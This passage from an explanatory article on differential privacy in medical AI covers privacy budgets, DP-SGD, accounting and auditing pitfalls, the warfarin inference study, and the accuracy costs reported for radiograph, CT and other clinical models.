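If a hospital publishes a new version of its model every year at ε = 1, a patient whose record was in the data throughout has a guarantee of only ε = 5 after five years. As the table shows, an attacker who was 1% sure at the start could then, in principle, become 60% sure. The values of ε also add up across hospitals. If two hospitals each release a model at ε = 1, someone treated at both has a guarantee of ε = 2, even if neither hospital knows about the other's release.

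Simply adding the budgets of separate releases often overstates the total privacy loss, because the sum covers the worst case, in which every release reveals as much as possible and all of them support the same inference. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) describes an "advanced composition theorem" that gives a better bound. For many releases with small budgets, the total grows roughly with the square root of their number, in exchange for a slightly larger δ. This matters a great deal for neural networks, since each of the thousands of training steps counts as a release.

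People call ε a budget because privacy loss accumulates. We can calculate how fast a budget runs out, but not how large it should be. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) describes the choice of ε as a social question, complicated by the privacy loss that builds up over a lifetime of studies and databases.

### What others can do with a released model

After releasing a model, the hospital cannot control what people do with it. They may compress it, adapt it to another task, combine it with other data or query it any number of times. Under the post-processing rule, none of this weakens the guarantee, because nothing computed from the output of a differentially private algorithm can reveal more than the output itself.

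The proof takes only a few lines. Let g be any calculation on the released model, and let S be any set of results. Suppose first that g involves no randomness. Then g(M(D)) falls in S exactly when M(D) is one of the models that g turns into a result in S. Call that set of models R. The definition covers every set of models, including R, so

P(g(M(D)) is in S) = P(M(D) is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in R) + δ = e^ε × P(g(M(D′)) is in S) + δ

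If g does use randomness, the same argument works for each way its random choices could turn out, and therefore also for their average.

An attack is a calculation on the released model, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's method. The same reasoning applies to distillation. If a hospital trains a teacher with differential privacy and uses its answers on public images to train a student, training the student is also a calculation on the teacher's output, so the student's guarantee is at least as strong as the teacher's.

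The rule holds only if g does not use the private records again. If the hospital fine-tunes the released model on the same patients' scans, or uses those scans to choose the best of ten versions, the original guarantee doesn't cover the result, and the hospital has to account for the extra use.

### Harm from taking part and harm from the findings

Differential privacy concerns the difference that one record makes. It does not prevent the harm that a study's findings can cause people.

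Dwork gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premium goes up after a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. The study has harmed her, but her premium would have gone up even if she had never taken part, because the finding doesn't depend on any one participant. The study also helps Mary, who learns of the danger and joins a programme to stop smoking. A definition of privacy that forbade this kind of harm would forbid medical research, so differential privacy promises Mary only that taking part makes almost no difference to what happens to her.

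The distinction is harder to accept when the model lets someone infer a fact that the patient has kept secret, unlike smoking, which the insurer already knew about. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) studies such a case with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding.

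The researchers fitted a simple model to the records of 2,644 patients to predict the dose from genotype, age, height, other medication and similar information. They then used the model to infer genotype from dose. An attacker who knows a patient's dose and background but not the genotype runs the model with each possible genotype and picks the one that best explains the real dose, taking into account how common each genotype is.

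For VKORC1, the attacker used the model to predict the genotype correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common genotype. A model built specifically to predict the genotype did only about 5 percentage points better. For CYP2C9, the attack did no better than guessing.

Fredrikson and colleagues, who concluded that dosing models pose a privacy risk, also tried the attack on 853 patients whose records they had kept out of the training data. The attack was only 3 percentage points more accurate on the training patients. So about 19 of the 22 points came from the biological link between VKORC1 and warfarin, which the model would have captured without any one patient's record. Only the remaining 3 points look like a leak from the training records. That gap was real, since on average it persisted when the researchers split the data in 100 other ways.

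Frank McSherry, who co-wrote the original definition, distinguishes secrets that people can keep by withholding their data from facts that others can infer about them anyway. By that standard, most of the warfarin result isn't a privacy failure. Kulynych and colleagues' formula suggests the same, because it compares an attacker who has the model with one who already has everyone else's records and could use them to fit nearly the same dosing model. Fredrikson and colleagues instead used a baseline attacker who knows only how common each genotype is.

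A patient whose employer works out their genotype has reason to complain, and may not care about this distinction. But their complaint is about the decision to publish a dosing model rather than the use of their record, and removing the record wouldn't help. Fredrikson and colleagues acknowledge that differential privacy doesn't explicitly aim to protect attributes such as genotype. They suggest restricting access to a model when its usefulness and patients' privacy fundamentally conflict.

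The warfarin experiment also included differentially private models. When the researchers trained the regression with ε of 1 or less, they found no difference between training patients and outsiders, as the definition would lead one to expect. The difference returned at ε = 5 and above.

At ε = 1, the attack on VKORC1 was only about 5 points better than guessing, both for patients in the data and for those outside it. Differential privacy does not promise this protection. The attack weakened because the noise blurred the link between gene and dose. The model relies on that link to recommend the right dose, so the noise that hid the genotype also made the advice worse.

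Two algorithms with the same ε can reveal different amounts, because one may reveal less than ε allows. Fredrikson and colleagues also released a noisy summary table of the data, from which anyone could fit a model, and it revealed more than the regression did. With the table, guesses of VKORC1 were more accurate for training patients than for other patients at every privacy level they tried, even ε = 0.25. This is consistent with the guarantee, since ε = 0.25 still allows a probability to rise by 28%.

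### When one person's data sits in another person's record

McSherry's test assumes that people's secrets are in their own records, but in medicine they are often in someone else's. Suppose a woman's discharge note records that her brother has Huntington's disease. Even if he refuses to let the hospital use his own records, or was never a patient there, her note remains in the training data.

The brother still has some protection. The guarantee limits the influence of the whole note, including the sentence about him. If no other note mentions him, ε limits how much the model can reveal from that sentence. But doctors copy family histories from one note to the next. If the sentence appears in five notes, a guarantee that covers one note at a time limits only the effect of removing one copy while the other four remain.

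Kulynych and colleagues say that the two datasets in the definition should differ by all the data that contains information about one person. This is straightforward for a table of blood tests. But with free text, nobody has a complete list of which notes mention whom, so even a guarantee for each patient isn't quite a guarantee for each person.

Genetic data raises a similar problem, because a sister's genome reveals part of her brother's. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from her record, including what they can learn about him. If the data includes many relatives, the combined influence of their records can be larger. According to Dwork and colleagues, researchers have since developed variants of the definition for records with known dependencies, but a hospital could use these only if it knew which patients were related.

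### Records, patients and hospitals

In the early papers on differential privacy, the data is a table with one row for each person, but medical datasets rarely have this structure. The same training run can have very different privacy guarantees depending on whether the two datasets in the definition differ by one record, one patient or one institution. This choice is called the unit of protection, and a value of ε means little without it.

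When a model is trained with ε = 1 for each record, a patient with several records gets a weaker guarantee. If a patient has five radiographs in the data, removing each one changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e, so removing all five changes it by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 148. The patient's guarantee is therefore ε = 5, and the cap on the attack AUC rises from 0.73 to 0.993.

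δ grows even faster, because each step also multiplies the allowances from other steps. For five radiographs, the total is δ × (1 + e + e² + e³ + e⁴), or about 86 times the original δ. Researchers call this reasoning group privacy. It applies to any group of records, whether they belong to one patient or to a family.

The calculation stops being useful for patients with many records. A typical woman in the mammogram dataset EMBED has 18 images. If ε is 1 for each record and δ is one divided by the number of records in the dataset, the formula gives her an ε of 18 and a δ of over 100. δ is a probability, so a value above 1 guarantees nothing. Methods that track the noise more exactly give a better bound, but the protection is still very weak.

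The same arithmetic shows why ε can't be negligible. Removing one record at a time eventually empties the dataset. If ε were far smaller than one divided by the number of records, the trained model would be almost the same with all the data as with none, so it would have learned almost nothing.

A smaller ambiguity is what it means for two datasets to differ in one record. Some papers mean that one dataset has an extra record, while others mean that both have the same number of records but one record has been replaced. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε under the first definition may weaken to 2ε under the second. Comparing published budgets therefore requires checking which definition each paper uses.

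Knolle and colleagues tested how well record-level privacy protects patients. They used two datasets, EMBED and PTB-XL, a set of electrocardiograms in which most patients have only one recording. On each dataset, they trained models at several privacy levels with a variant of DP-SGD, the standard method of adding noise during training. They set δ to one divided by the number of records and, as in the rest of the audit, scored each patient by their most exposed record.

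Patients' exposure fell as ε became smaller. Knolle and colleagues also compared the scores with the highest attack AUC that the record-level guarantee allows. No patient exceeded that maximum in most settings, even though many had several records, but some did at ε = 1.

This doesn't contradict the theory, because the audit compares models trained on all of a patient's records with models trained on none of them, whereas the cap applies to adding or removing one record. Knolle and colleagues describe the result as expected and say that patient-level accounting could mitigate it.

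Chance may also explain part of it. Knolle and colleagues calculated their caps from the exact noise in training, which gives lower values than the 0.73 in the table. If the combined noise of a long training run follows a single bell curve, as it roughly does, the cap for the electrocardiograms at ε = 1 is about 0.58. The audit's standard error is about 0.04, so roughly one in fifty records with no exposure would score above 0.58 by chance, and a patient with many records has more chances of such a score. Weaker privacy levels have higher caps, which scores would seldom reach by chance, and this could also explain why patients exceeded the cap only at ε = 1.

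So the experiment doesn't show how much of the excess comes from patients having several records. The case for patient-level accounting doesn't depend on that amount, because mathematically a record-level guarantee doesn't cap the risk to a patient with several records.

Under patient-level accounting, D contains all of a patient's records and D′ contains none of them. An attacker who wants to know whether the patient was in the data is trying to tell these two cases apart, so the caps in the table apply to patients. At ε = 1, no patient could have a true attack AUC above 0.73 (plus a tiny amount for δ), however many mammograms they had.

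Hiding everything a patient contributed requires more noise for the same ε than hiding a single record. Hospitals that train a model together might also want to hide whether a particular hospital took part. The noise would then have to hide the data of thousands of patients at once, which is practical only if a great many hospitals take part.

A hospital can reduce the extra noise by limiting how many records each patient contributes. With one record per patient, as in the retinal dataset FairVision, the record-level and patient-level guarantees are the same. But for a woman with 18 mammograms in EMBED, a limit of one would mean discarding 17.

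## How a model is trained with differential privacy

The definition limits how much one record can change a model, but it doesn't specify how to train a model within that limit. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) limit each record's influence at every training step, using an algorithm called differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). They explain that training normally and adding noise to the finished weights works badly, because nobody has a useful bound on how far one record can move the final weights of a neural network. The noise would have to cover the worst case, and that much noise would ruin the model.

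### One training step

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that describes how changing each weight would change the loss. Its norm is its overall length, so a record whose gradient has a large norm pulls hard on the model. Each step of DP-SGD goes as follows:

1. Pick a random batch. Each of the N records enters it independently with probability q = L/N, so L is the expected batch size.
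2. Compute a separate gradient for every record in the batch. Ordinary training needs only their average.
3. Clip the gradients. If a gradient's norm exceeds a chosen limit C, scale it down to C and keep its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every number in the total. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
5. Divide by L and move the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

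Suppose a batch contains four patients whose gradients have norms of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 30, and the clipping threshold C is 1. The last patient may have a disease that hasn't appeared earlier in training, or a wrong label. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all four gradients point in the same direction.

| Patient | Norm before clipping | Share of total | Norm after clipping | Share of total |
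|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2% | 0.5 | 15% |
| B | 0.8 | 2% | 0.8 | 24% |
| C | 1.2 | 4% | 1.0 | 30% |
| D | 30 | 92% | 1.0 | 30% |
| Total | 32.5 | | 3.3 | |

Removing any one patient changes the clipped total by at most 1, whereas removing patient D would change the unclipped total by 30. If σ = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so a noisy total of 3 could easily come from the batch with patient D (3.3 before noise) or without (2.3). Dividing the noisy total by four gives an update of about 0.8, give or take 0.25.

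Clipping distorts the average gradient because it shrinks the largest patient gradients the most. A smaller C increases this distortion, but a larger C requires more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median norm of the unclipped gradients, which is 1 in this batch. Measuring that median on patients' records also uses some of the privacy budget.

DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients and leaves the radiographs and laboratory results unchanged, according to the review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026). News reports often say that differential privacy adds noise to patients' data, which is true of some other methods, but DP-SGD is the most widely used in medicine. The difference matters for accuracy because DP-SGD adds noise once for all the patients in a batch.

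### Why large cohorts pay less

One record can change the total by at most C, however many records are in the batch, so for a given σ the same amount of noise is added to the total. Dividing by L therefore leaves less noise in the average when the batch is larger. In the example, the noise in the average was 0.25. With 4,000 similar patients in the batch, it would be 0.00025, while the average gradient would still be about 0.8.

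A hospital can't simply enlarge its batches, though, because each patient would then take part in more steps. Abadi and colleagues prove that, over a certain range of settings, a budget of ε holds for T steps if σ is at least a constant times

q × √(T × log(1/δ)) / ε

The noise in the average is σC/L. Since q = L/N, the batch size cancels, and the noise is proportional to

C × √(T × log(1/δ)) / (N × ε)

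In this range, larger batches from the same patients don't reduce the noise, but doubling the number of patients halves it. Below this range, σ grows more slowly than the batch size, so larger batches do help. The batch size at which the range begins is roughly proportional to N × √(ε/T), according to *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

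A cohort ten times larger allows batches ten times larger, which cuts the noise in each average to a tenth at the same ε. Training then takes ten times the computation for the same number of steps. McKenna and colleagues found that extra data brings little benefit if the amount of computation doesn't grow with it.

### From thousands of steps to one budget

The proof assumes that the attacker can see every noisy update. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a run of 10,000 steps with q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. Adding up the budgets of the steps would give an ε of over 200, while the best general composition theorem of the time gave 9.34 and their own method, the moments accountant, gives 1.26.

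The moments accountant tracks the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how much more probable an output is with the record than without it. This loss varies at random, and some outputs even point the wrong way. The accountant summarises how often large losses occur in one step by a number α(λ), the logarithm of the average of e^(λ × loss). These numbers add up across steps, and the total gives the guarantee:

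δ = the smallest value of e^(α(λ) − λε) over all choices of λ

Random sampling adds a great deal of privacy, because at q = 1% a patient is absent from about 99% of the steps and the attacker doesn't know which ones.

Different accounting methods can give different budgets for the same model. In *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy*, Ziller, Usynin and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on children's chest radiographs and calculated an ε of 0.52 with one method and about 0.6 with another. For a model that outlines the liver in CT scans, the two figures were 0.12 and 0.35. Comparing published budgets therefore requires knowing the accounting method, but the medical review's table of 29 studies that used DP-SGD lists no method for eight of them.

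### Batches and trial runs

The usual privacy accounting is correct only if each record enters each batch independently, which is called Poisson sampling. Most training software instead shuffles the records and divides them into batches of equal size, which is more convenient. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that batches are built by shuffling in practice, although their analysis assumes independent sampling, and for years researchers treated the difference as harmless.

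The difference in ε between Poisson sampling and shuffling can be large. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) compares them for one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.000001. With Poisson sampling, ε is below 1.96. With shuffling, it is above 10.99, a guarantee so weak that it rules out almost nothing. This is partly because shuffling puts every record in exactly one batch per pass, so the other batches reveal information about which batch contains it.

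These figures are for the worst case. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) attacked real networks trained with shuffling and a stated ε of 1. With batches of 100, the attack showed that the true ε was at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000, it showed only that ε was at least 0.96, which is consistent with the stated value. They also tested a sloppier procedure that forms the batches first and then shuffles only their order. With that procedure, the true ε was at least 1 when the stated value was 0.1. The violations mostly required small batches and an attacker with strong access to the training process, but the guarantee is supposed to hold against such attackers too.

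Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, report that most practical implementations still shuffle the data but state the privacy figure for Poisson sampling. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) also finds that many large implementations shuffle for efficiency. Shuffling is avoidable, since Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scalable DP-SGD* how to do Poisson sampling on very large datasets. Google used a version of their method to train the language model described in *VaultGemma* (2025), and kept the batches the same size by adding blanks, which made up less than 2% of each batch.

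Training still needs noise even when batches are sampled correctly. Ertan and van Dijk prove that for one shuffled pass of 10,000 batches, if σ is below 0.23, the strongest possible attacker can get both error rates down to about 27%. A similar limit applies to Poisson sampling. This attacker sees every noisy update. A hospital that publishes only the final model reveals less, but nobody has a general proof of how much less.

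Trial runs are also often left out of the privacy accounting. Developers usually train many versions of a model with different settings and release the best. If they use patients' records to choose it, the privacy budget has to cover that choice too. Abadi and colleagues note that one could add up the privacy loss from every run, but that other rules give a smaller total when only the best model matters. A hospital can avoid the problem by choosing its settings on public data.

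### Attacking one's own model

A proof gives an upper limit on ε. An audit gives a lower limit, by turning the inequality from the previous section around:

ε ≥ log( (true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate )

The auditor picks a record that should be easy to detect, trains many models with it and many without, and runs a membership inference attack to guess which models were trained on it. The auditor then calculates a lower bound on ε from the attack's true and false positive rates, using a low estimate of the first and a high estimate of the second to allow for chance. If this bound exceeds the stated ε, the privacy claim is false, but a smaller bound doesn't prove the claim true, because a better attack or a different record might have exposed a violation.

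Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited a method that recognised handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy at a stated ε of 0.21, which was about thirty times better than the state of the art for ε. They added one mislabelled digit with a checkerboard in the corner to the training data, then trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without. Their attack flagged 4,922 models in the first group and 174 in the second as having been trained on that digit. Even with a generous allowance for chance, these results meant that ε had to be above 2.79. They calculated that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the stated ε.

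The error occurred because the code divided each gradient by the batch size before clipping it, but set the noise as if the division came afterwards. In the four-patient example, dividing first gives norms of 0.125, 0.2, 0.3 and 7.5, so clipping at 1 affects only patient D, who then contributes 1 to the update. The noise is still 0.25, which is enough to hide a contribution of 0.25 but not D's. In the real code, with batches of 4,096, the noise was too small by a factor of 4,096. The developers accepted the finding and increased the noise. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier, very similar mistakes.

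Newer audits are more sensitive or need less computation. The method in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) could distinguish a true ε of 1.57 from a stated ε of 1.27. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) detected the division mistake with an audit designed to need only one training run. However, Annamalai and colleagues avoided such audits because they found the resulting limits too loose.

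Auditors can also test the code directly. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) ran privacy software on two datasets that differed in one record, using the same random numbers each time, and looked for differences between the runs that shouldn't be there. They found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. There may be more, because they stopped at the first bug in each implementation.

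One violation was in Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD. Opacus uses the exact number of records to scale the updates, and that number changes when someone leaves the dataset. This matters mainly for small datasets. The logistic regression in another library, Diffprivlib, takes its list of possible answers from the data. If only one patient has a certain rare disease, the disease's presence on the list reveals that a patient with it took part. No violations were found in Google's JAX Privacy or TensorFlow Privacy.

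Some common network components also break the privacy guarantee. Batch normalisation rescales each record's values using averages over the whole batch, so one patient affects the gradients of the others, and clipping no longer limits that patient's influence. Ziller and colleagues' software removes batch normalisation automatically.

### Pretraining on public data

DP-SGD does much less damage to a model that has already learned most of what it needs. Developers therefore often pretrain a model on public data without privacy, then use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on private records. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) report in *Position* that the best model trained from scratch at ε = 8 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, was about 39% accurate. A model pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1, about the same as the best non-private model trained on ImageNet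 alone.

Tramèr and colleagues object to calling a model private when the guarantee covers only its fine-tuning data. The web text and images used for pretraining include things that people posted for another purpose or that someone else posted about them, and the model may memorise these. A person whose data leaked from a "private" model would learn that the developers had never counted it as data to protect. Tramèr and colleagues fear that this would erode trust in other uses of differential privacy, such as the census.

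They also doubt that the impressive results carry over to medicine. All ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, a popular test of private fine-tuning, are also categories in ImageNet, so the pretrained model can already recognize them. Medical images are much rarer on the web. Without fine-tuning, one large web-trained model was 59.6% accurate at sorting tissue images into two classes, where guessing gives 50%. Fine-tuning can sometimes make up some of this deficit. The largest pretrained models are also too big to run on users' own devices, so using one may mean sending private data to another company.

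*Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) defends the approach on practical grounds, noting that several groups have privately fine-tuned large language models with only modest losses and that good accuracy seems to require public pretraining in some settings. This is a strong argument about accuracy, but it doesn't answer the objection about consent. Tramèr and colleagues suggest pretraining only on carefully selected data, or on data whose owners agreed, though it is unclear whether this would work as well.

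For a hospital, the objection matters most when the pretraining data is medical. A hospital that pretrains on holiday photographs and fine-tunes with DP-SGD still gives its own patients the full guarantee. If it pretrains on a public collection of radiographs instead, the fine-tuning privacy budget does not cover the people in that collection, and any of the hospital's own patients who are also in it are only partly protected.

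### How far private training has scaled

The alternative is to use DP-SGD from the start. McKenna and colleagues studied what that requires by training language models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 noise levels. For a given amount of computation, the best private model was typically at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, improvement largely stopped at 114 million weights, and more computation hardly helped without data from more people or a larger ε. They estimated that training a billion-weight model well could take data from a billion people at an ε of about 10.

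Google released VaultGemma, which has a billion weights, later in 2025. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 specialised chips. Each batch had about 518,000 examples, more than the number of records in the largest dataset in Knolle and colleagues' audit. With batches of that size and σ = 0.61, the noise in each average was only about a millionth of C.

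Google didn't need data from a billion people because its unit of protection is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and its 13 trillion tokens of training data make up roughly 13 billion sequences. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for a person or a document than ε = 2 suggests. A document could enter the data up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. By the rule for groups of records, a short document with seven copies has an ε of up to 14. Long documents are split across several sequences, which weakens their protection in the same way.

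VaultGemma performs much worse than Gemma 3, a non-private Google model of the same size, and about as well as the much older GPT-2.

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy: school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible ending | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA: recalling facts | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

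Privacy may not explain the whole gap, since VaultGemma uses the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2. Its especially poor score on TriviaQA is consistent with being unable to memorise details that appear in only a few places. When Google prompted it with 50-token passages from about a million training samples, it never reproduced the text that followed, even approximately. Every non-private Gemma model did so at a measurable rate.

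No language model larger than VaultGemma appears to have been trained entirely with differential privacy since its release. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) credits VaultGemma's developers with the first private model of a billion weights trained from scratch, and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still uses it as the example of private pretraining. As that audit notes, VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers only its pretraining data. A hospital that fine-tunes the model on discharge notes has to use DP-SGD again to give the patients in those notes a guarantee.

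## What the guarantee costs in medical accuracy

Medical models also lose accuracy under differential privacy, but the loss varies widely. In a January 2026 review of 74 studies, Mohammadi and colleagues found that performance mostly holds up near ε = 10 and often drops sharply near ε = 1. The table shows six of the results they collected. Accuracy here means the share of correct answers.

| Data | Measure | Without DP | Strict budget | Looser budget |
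|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | AUC | 0.90 | 0.84 (ε = 0.5) | 0.87 (ε = 7.9) |
| Abdominal CT scans | AUC | 0.997 | 0.92 (ε = 0.5) | 0.993 (ε = 8) |
| Brain MRI scans | Accuracy | 90% | 82% (ε = 1) | 90% (ε = 10) |
| Recordings of disordered speech | Accuracy | 99% | 88% (ε = 0.9) | 95% (ε = 7.5) |
| Magnified skin photographs | Accuracy | 69% | 43% (ε = 3) | 61% (ε = 10) |
| Tabular records | AUC | 0.98 | 0.70 (ε = 1) | 0.92 (ε = 10) |

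Few of the 74 studies tested a range of privacy budgets, and small differences in accuracy between budgets may mean little. One study of tissue images reports 81% accuracy at ε = 2.9 and 78% at ε = 10. A higher ε means less noise, which shouldn't make a model worse, so the difference probably comes from chance or from other training settings. Mohammadi and colleagues call performance near ε = 10 clinically acceptable, but the privacy guarantee at that level is so loose that it rules out almost nothing.

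Dataset size, pretraining and the difficulty of the task explain much of the spread. Noise does less damage when the dataset is large or the model is pretrained. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the big losses on skin photographs and speech largely to small datasets and varied inputs. The tabular result also reflects a different method, which adds noise to the data or the outputs instead of the gradients and tends to reduce accuracy more.

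### A large radiograph collection and a small CT collection

The first two rows of the table come from Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*. They used 193,311 chest radiographs from 45,016 patients to train a model to recognise eight findings, such as fluid around the lungs. For a second model, they used abdominal CT scans from 1,625 patients, 867 of whom had pancreatic cancer. They pretrained the radiograph model on MIMIC-CXR, the public collection that Knolle and colleagues also used, but had no pretrained weights for the CT model.

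| ε | AUC, chest radiographs | AUC, pancreatic cancer on CT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.831 | 0.868 |
| 0.54 | 0.840 | 0.926 |
| 1.06 | 0.850 | 0.956 |
| 2.04 | 0.858 | 0.975 |
| 4.71 | 0.869 | 0.983 |
| About 8 | 0.874 | 0.993 |
| No DP | 0.897 | 0.997 |

At ε = 7.89, the radiograph model kept 97% of its AUC. That figure slightly overstates how much performance it kept, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The model kept 94% of its advantage over guessing at ε = 7.89 and 83% at ε = 0.29.

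The CT model did surprisingly well for one trained on only 975 scans. Its drop in AUC at ε = 8 was not statistically significant, although a test on 325 patients could easily miss a small difference. The effect of the small dataset appears at the strictest privacy budgets. As ε fell from 1.06 to 0.29, the CT model's AUC dropped by nearly 0.09, while the AUC of the radiograph model, which had 153,502 training images, dropped by 0.02.

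When AUC is high, a small drop can also mean a large relative increase in ranking errors. Without differential privacy, the CT model had a 0.3% chance of ranking a patient without cancer above one with it. At ε = 1.06, the chance was 4.4%, about fifteen times as high. For the radiograph model, the corresponding chance rose from 10.3% to 15.0%.

The two columns don't offer equal protection at the same ε. The CT guarantee covers a patient, because each patient had one scan. However, its δ of 0.001, about one divided by the number of training patients, gives weaker protection than theorists recommend. The radiograph guarantee covers only a single image. For a patient with four images, close to the average in this collection, the simple rule for groups of records multiplies ε by four, so 0.29 becomes 1.16 and 7.89 becomes about 32.

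### Choosing a starting point

The same research group has since measured how much the choice of pretraining matters. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained one type of network from five starting points on 591,884 chest radiographs from five collections. The table gives the average AUC for five findings. For the last column, they trained each model on four collections and tested it on the fifth, to imitate use at a new hospital.

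| Starting point | No DP | ε ≤ 1 | ε ≤ 1, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.639 | 0.521 | 0.510 |
| Labelled photographs (ImageNet) | 0.846 | 0.668 | 0.629 |
| 1.7 billion unlabelled web images (DINOv3) | 0.857 | 0.732 | 0.673 |
| Labelled chest radiographs (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.765 |
| The same radiographs, pretrained with DP | 0.844 | 0.772 | 0.706 |

Without differential privacy, almost any pretrained network gave a similar result. At ε ≤ 1, pretraining on radiographs instead of photographs added 15 points. The advantage was largest, at 31 points, on the smallest collection, which had 12,000 training images. Without differential privacy, the advantage on that collection was 6 points.

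Some of this advantage arises because the networks pretrained on radiographs had already learned to recognise the same five findings. In 7 of the 100 private training runs, the model performed best after the first pass through the data, and further private training made it worse. All seven runs had started from networks pretrained on radiographs. A hospital that wants to detect a disease missing from the public collections would probably gain less from this pretraining. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also trained the radiograph-based networks more slowly than the others, so their comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the starting point.

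The advantage also depends on how closely the public images resemble the hospital's own. MIMIC-CXR's images come from emergency patients. When the test hospital's images came mainly from intensive care, the network pretrained on photographs did slightly better than the one pretrained on MIMIC-CXR, with an AUC of 0.674 against 0.662.

Tramèr and colleagues' objection that "public" data can be sensitive too applies to pretraining on radiographs. The networks in the last row of the table partly address this because they were pretrained on MIMIC-CXR under a guarantee of ε = 7.93 for each image. They scored about 5 points lower than networks pretrained on the same images without the guarantee, but still 4 points higher than networks that started from web images.

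Training fewer weights also helps preserve accuracy. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of added ones, so the noise affects fewer weights. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tried it on two collections, starting from a model pretrained on radiographs, and it roughly halved the accuracy lost to privacy at ε ≤ 1. On one collection, the AUC was 0.943 without privacy, 0.905 with ordinary private training and 0.925 with private training using LoRA.

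### What changes inside the network

An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer turns the features into probabilities. Differential privacy could damage the features or the final layer. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (Tayebi Arasteh, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by freezing the features of privately trained networks and fitting a new final layer to them. Its main results are from PadChest, a collection of 110,525 radiographs.

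| Starting point | No DP | With DP | DP features, new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs | 0.888 | 0.745 (ε = 1.0) | 0.825 |
| Unlabelled web images | 0.895 | 0.756 (ε = 0.7) | 0.816 |
| Labelled chest radiographs | 0.900 | 0.839 (ε = 0.7) | 0.872 |

The new layer recovered roughly half of the loss in each case, so the private features contained diagnostic information that the original final layer had not used. The improvement was largest for pneumonia, where the AUC rose by 10 to 11 points.

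Fitting the new layer to patients' records would use more of the privacy budget, and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues didn't calculate how much. But their result suggests a hospital could leave the features unchanged and use its whole budget on the final layer. The pretraining study tested that approach. It beat private training of the whole network in 10 of 12 comparisons and scored 2 points higher on average across all 12.

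The other half of the loss was in the features. Differential privacy changed them, but not simply by making all radiographs look more alike to the model. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues calculated an effective dimension, which is 1 if the features vary in only one direction and 768 if they vary equally in all directions. For networks pretrained on photographs, it was 7.8 without privacy, 3.4 at ε = 8.6 and 9.2 at ε = 1.0. The other starting points followed different patterns, and the effective dimension had almost no correlation with accuracy.

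### Missed and false diagnoses

AUC summarises a model's performance across all thresholds, but a hospital has to choose one. Performance at a single threshold can be described by sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the model clears. In the pretraining study, models trained from the best starting point averaged 81.0% sensitivity and 78.1% specificity without differential privacy, and 77.9% and 72.1% at ε ≤ 1.

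Suppose a hospital uses these models on 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have the condition.

| Model | AUC | Missed diagnoses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on radiographs, no DP | 0.871 | 190 | 1,971 |
| Pretrained on radiographs, ε ≤ 1 | 0.821 | 221 | 2,511 |
| Pretrained on photographs, no DP | 0.846 | 213 | 2,205 |
| Pretrained on photographs, ε ≤ 1 | 0.668 | 334 | 3,681 |

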